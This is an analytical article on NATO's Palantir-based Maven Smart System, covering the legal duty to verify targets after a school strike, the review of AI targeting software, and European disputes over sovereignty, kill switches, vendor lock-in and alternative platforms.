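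Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but they argue that it carried the error into an operation at great speed and left fewer chances to catch it. Their argument relies on reports that AI systems played some part in the operation. Those reports do not establish that MSS proposed the school as a target, or that its speed stopped anyone from checking. By mid-July the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the strike.

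The public evidence better supports the neglected database as the cause. An equally outdated printed list could have led to the same strike. But this does little to help the defenders' case. If the record did pass through MSS, either a system that combines well over a hundred sources failed to bring up the one fact that mattered, or somebody saw it and went ahead with the strike.

### Who checks the software

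The main legal duty, under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They cannot hand this duty to software, so much of the argument is about what counts as "feasible". Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once rapid, automated targeting becomes normal, commanders and lawyers will expect less checking and treat more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes. The technology could also lead them to expect more checking, because an officer who can call up a recent image in seconds has less excuse for not looking at it.

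NATO adopted six principles of its own with its first AI strategy in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Traceability bears directly on the Minab problem, because an officer who can trace a target record to its source can also see how old the record is. But the principles are general commitments and set no maximum error rate or minimum review time.

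Article 36 of the same protocol also requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Most NATO members are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. NATO itself is not a party, so the article does not oblige it to review a system that an alliance agency buys. Each government could review MSS NATO before its officers use it, or assume that another has done so.

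It is getting harder for a government to argue that decision-support software needs no review because it doesn't fire weapons. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to pass potential targets to Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that elements of Palantir's platform can now be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. The quality of that approval matters a great deal because it is the only human step left.

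In 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn its principles into practice, starting with a certification standard. It is unclear whether the board has examined MSS NATO, and NATO does not appear to have published a review of the system against the principles or the law of targeting. The approvals NATO has announced cover ACO's requirements and the network's security.

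*NATO acquires Palantir's Maven AI system to modernize military operations*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, labels the purchase an "AI hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and records no actual harm. An AI model generated the label from news coverage, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. The model's output was also inconsistent, classing most articles about the purchase as describing a hazard but a few as describing an "incident", in one case because the system was expected to be operational within 30 days. The label is a fair reminder that targeting software can kill people, but it is not an assessment of this system.

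Any proper review of MSS NATO would have to be repeated as the system changes. A lawyer who approved it in March 2025 would have seen none of the 50 or so applications that staff have since built on it. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a fight over who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits for AI models. NATO faces the same question each time it connects a new model to the system.

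## The dispute over dependence on Palantir and the United States

NATO can choose which AI models it connects to MSS NATO, but they all work through one American company's platform. European governments disagree about whether relying on it is safe while their relations with Washington are tense, and about how much control a Palantir customer has.

Task Force Maven and Palantir say that NATO has all the control it needs. David told AFCEA that there is "a lot of misinformation about sovereignty". He said that NATO owns its data, runs the system on servers in its own data centre and controls every software update, which he called "full sovereignty". Fiona Bradley, a deployment strategist at Palantir, said that the alliance also owns all the MSS NATO software.

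France, Germany and the Netherlands want European systems, even if they are less mature. According to AFCEA, General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions.

Poland and the United Kingdom have bought Palantir's software for their own forces because it already works and connects to their allies' systems. When Poland signed a letter of intent with Palantir in October 2025, Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz argued that Ukraine's army was already using the company's products very well, according to PAP Biznes' *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC*.

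These governments mean different things by control, and an army can have one kind without another. It can own all its data but have no say in how the software is updated, or run a system that no outsider can switch off but that it could not afford to replace.

### Data, servers and updates

David's claim is strongest on data and servers. He and Bradley both say MSS NATO runs on NATO's own networks, which is consistent with the security accreditation the system received in June 2026. Bradley also said Palantir does not own any customer's data.

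Germany's objection is more about access to data than ownership. In April 2026 the head of its cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to access the national military database, according to the Reuters report *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026). Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice president for the UK and Europe, told Reuters that customers decide whether the company's employees help operate the system. He said any who did would be citizens of the country concerned and hold the required security clearance.

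That is a good answer for a customer that can manage without Palantir's staff, but NATO has used their help in training and in preparing an exercise. This doesn't show that the staff saw classified data. Mosley's rule about citizenship is hard to apply to a headquarters that serves 32 countries, since an American engineer would presumably qualify.

Poland's government has made more specific promises than NATO. Its defence ministry said Palantir would not hold the encryption keys, connect to the system from outside or see any of the army's data (Faisal, 2026, *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal*). The ministry's own cyber incident team is to log and monitor every operation. NATO could adopt the same rules, and may already have, but David described its control only in general terms.

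Control over updates means that NATO decides whether and when to install them, so it can test new versions first and Palantir cannot change the system without NATO's agreement. But NATO still depends on Palantir to write security fixes.

Americans are also among those who make these decisions for NATO. Two US Army officers lead Task Force Maven, and an American general commands ACO. They serve the alliance in those posts, with the allies' acceptance. Still, the "full sovereignty" that David described belongs to an alliance that includes the United States, so it gives limited reassurance to a European government that fears a quarrel with Washington.

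### Who owns the software

Bradley's statement that NATO owns the software is probably not literally true. Palantir sells the Maven Smart System to several governments and is unlikely to have given NATO ownership of the core product.

The US government does not seem to own that core either. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that in May 2023 the Pentagon published a redacted notice justifying its noncompetitive purchase of proprietary Palantir software for Project Maven. The British contract is for "licencing and support", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). A licence lets a customer use software without owning it.

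In the American arrangement, Palantir keeps the core platform and the customer owns what it builds on top. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes an example in which US agencies can train NVIDIA's Nemotron models on their own data and keep full ownership of the results, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Palantir's software manages operations and data permissions. This is a vendor's account of a different product, so it doesn't establish who owns the applications that American soldiers build in Maven.

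Bradley may have meant that NATO owns its installed copy, its settings and the 50 or so applications its staff have built. That would be close to the American arrangement. If NATO also owns the source code, it got a much better deal, because it could hire another company to maintain the system.

NATO's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. Military secrecy does not rule out releasing some of the terms. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, offers a redacted copy of its own Palantir contract on request, starting 90 days after the award.

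### The "kill switch"

In mid-October 2026 Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, a military-grade satellite service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink network. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made interceptor drones harder to use against Russian attacks. American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Gray reported that Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

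Reuters asked Mosley on 21 October whether the same thing could happen to Maven. He called the news about Starlink "extremely concerning" but said that Palantir's customers had full operational control of their software. He said there were "no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off".

The technical difference between the two products supports him. Starshield is a service whose terminals need the provider's satellites to work, so the provider can restrict it remotely. MSS NATO is software on NATO's own servers. If the classified network is properly isolated, an engineer in the United States has no connection through which to shut it down. Palantir also has a strong commercial reason to tell the truth, since it could lose every foreign army it supplies if one hidden kill switch were discovered.

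However, Mosley was speaking for the seller, and software can stop working without a remote command. Some programs shut down when their licence expires, and a customer can unknowingly install a hidden function with an update. NATO could check for both by reading its licence terms and inspecting the source code. In their published remarks, neither Mosley nor David said whether NATO is allowed to inspect the code.

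MSS NATO also depends on imagery and reports from member states, as a European platform would. If a government stopped sharing them, the software would still run but with less data.

### How a running system could decay

If Palantir ended its support for MSS NATO, the system would probably keep working at first. But if a security flaw were later found, NATO would have no patch from the manufacturer, and the authorities that had accepted the risk of running MSS on the classified network would have to decide whether to keep accepting it.

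Other faults would accumulate. When one of the 15 connected systems changed its data format, its link to the ontology would stop working until somebody rewrote the link. NATO's staff could make some of these repairs, because they already write applications and data rules. But they would struggle to fix the platform's core without its source code and the people who know it. New AI models might also need features that the old platform lacked.

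The US government could stop Palantir from supporting MSS NATO without using a kill switch. American export law can require permission to export military software and provide technical help with it. If Washington withdrew that permission, Palantir could not lawfully send patches or engineers, even if it wanted to. Neither NATO nor Palantir has said publicly which export rules apply to MSS NATO.

Mosley told Reuters that customers can operate Maven "independently of us" and that many military and corporate customers do. But operating a system is easier than maintaining it for years, and those customers presumably still receive updates.

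The United States seems unlikely to cut NATO off completely, because American officers also use MSS NATO and a cut-off would damage a headquarters that an American general commands. Washington could more easily put pressure on a single country that had bought Maven for its national forces, so the risk is probably greater for Poland than for Allied Command Operations.

The American version of Maven has already lost a major component, Anthropic's language model Claude. The Pentagon ordered its removal in 2026 after it and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use, in what CSIS describes as a contract dispute. The reasons had nothing to do with whether the software worked.

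The loss was bearable because language models in MSS can be replaced. ACO could also replace a model in MSS NATO, although staff would have to retest any applications built around it. Replacing Palantir's platform would be much harder because the models and applications all connect to it.

### What leaving would cost

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when dissatisfied. In a hypothetical case, a rival system would save NATO €10 million a year, but switching to it would cost €50 million. NATO would need five years to recover that cost, so a commander with a three-year posting would have little reason to start the switch. Each new application built on the old system would make switching more expensive.

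Official statements from the United Kingdom offer evidence of lock-in. The UK Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a new agreement without competition in December 2025 because, it said, changing supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". Luke Pollard, a defence minister, also cited a rule for cases where only one supplier can meet the need and no reasonable alternative exists, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. In a written answer of 4 March 2026, *Ministry of Defence* (Pollard, 2026), he said the ministry made the direct award to maintain the continuity of critical capabilities.

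The ministry needed a legal ground for avoiding a competition, so it had an incentive to stress the difficulties. Even so, it committed £240.6 million on that basis for three years from April 2026. The agreement covers more of Palantir's software than Maven alone, and British forces have had longer than NATO to become dependent on it.

To switch to another system, NATO would have to reconnect 15 systems, replace some 50 applications, retrain thousands of users and obtain a new security accreditation. Owning the data would help, because NATO could export its records. But it would also have to translate the relations between them, such as which vehicle belongs to which unit, into the new system's data model. Switching is likely to become harder, since David expected "hundreds of builders" to be writing software for MSS NATO by the end of 2026.

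Common data standards reduce this cost. If NATO labels an image "not for targeting" in a standard format, any system that follows the standard can read the label. Without a standard, engineers would first have to work out how Palantir stores the restriction. But the standards David named cover only such labels, so they don't help engineers move applications or rebuild connections.

Outside applications also reduce NATO's dependence on Palantir. NATO does not have to buy every tool from Palantir, and it could move the European products it has connected to MSS to another platform. But each company has adapted its product to Palantir's platform and would have to adapt it again. A wide choice of compatible tools also gives NATO more reason to stay with that platform.

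Allies' purchases strengthen the lock-in further. The British agreement describes the software as interoperable with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Polish officials assessed Maven's compatibility with NATO's commands before choosing it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026). Poland thus had a reason to buy the same system as NATO, and its purchase gives NATO another reason to keep Maven.

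### Governments choose differently

In their investigation *'A new kind of power'*, Brommersma and Cadwalladr (2026) report that Palantir does business with national governments in at least 11 European countries, and they put its European contracts at €1.4 billion. The experts they cite call this reliance dangerous because of the company's ties to the White House and the politics of its founders Alex Karp and Peter Thiel. They also report that Denmark was in advanced talks on a major purchase of Palantir technology but dropped it after Trump's threats against Greenland. Switzerland, which is not in NATO, has repeatedly rejected Palantir's software for its military on national security grounds.

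Poland, by contrast, signed a contract for Maven on 27 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*). The contract runs for five years and is worth $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). The Polish version, called Saturn, will combine data from drones, satellites and radars and help select targets.

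Earlier that month, activists and some politicians had marched to the presidential palace in Warsaw. They demanded an independent, public audit of the risks and a debate in parliament before anything was signed. Rzeczpospolita, citing a news service run by a defence ministry institute, reported that the government relied instead on checks by its own special services and military staff. Those checks may have been thorough, but the public could not examine them.

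Governments that want a European system do not yet have one that matches Palantir's. In a November 2026 Reuters survey of the field, published by The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, some officials said Europe had no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience. The table shows the state of the main projects at that time. The detail about the brigade in Lithuania comes from InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the survey.

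| Project | Status in November 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia, France's military AI platform | Several suppliers planned, with some contracts due by the end of the year | A version ready for the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany's data platform | A shortlist of a handful of products, without Palantir | Deployment from 2027 |
| The Dutch replacement for Palantir | The military is meeting possible suppliers | A European alternative within two years |
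| Clarity, from the German company Helsing | Newly unveiled | A first version for Germany's brigade in Lithuania within months |

Arcadia has made the most public progress: France tested it during a NATO exercise in June 2026. By that month, the Dutch House of Representatives had called for an alternative within two years, and the Dutch plan follows that call. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch arms procurement minister, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making but that it is "very fragmented".

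A person familiar with the German shortlist said that none of the products would match Palantir's, but that they should meet about 80 percent of the need within a year. This is one anonymous estimate about unfinished work, and its value depends on what the other 20 percent includes. Germany could do without some planning tools for a while, but a missing connection to MSS NATO would be a bigger problem.

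Buying from a European supplier would not remove dependence. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that German officials fear Arcadia would replace reliance on the United States with reliance on France. *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Clarity runs on customers' own servers, but Maven also runs on NATO's own servers. The buyer would gain a supplier under a different government, which matters a lot if the buyer trusts that government more than the US government.

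Karp, who is also Palantir's chief executive, is dismissive of such reasoning. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that he told European journalists on the day Poland signed that the officials responsible for innovation policy either lacked competence or were unwilling to make difficult decisions. In the summer he had told shareholders that Europe would have "rampant terrorism" without Palantir's products. He has an obvious interest in the matter, and Brommersma and Cadwalladr quote no evidence from him for the claim about terrorism.

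His criticism is stronger on timing. General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands ACO, told Reuters that he had yet to find another product that combines such diverse data as flexibly. A European army that had to fight Russia in 2027 would be better off with Maven than with a partly built replacement, but if a serious break with the United States came first, it would be better off having started on the replacement. Poland borders Ukraine and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, while Denmark has faced American threats against Greenland, so it's not surprising that they judged the two dangers differently.

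All ACO headquarters use MSS NATO, so any member's forces, including Germany's and France's, would depend on it in an operation that ACO commanded, even if their own country had refused to buy Maven.
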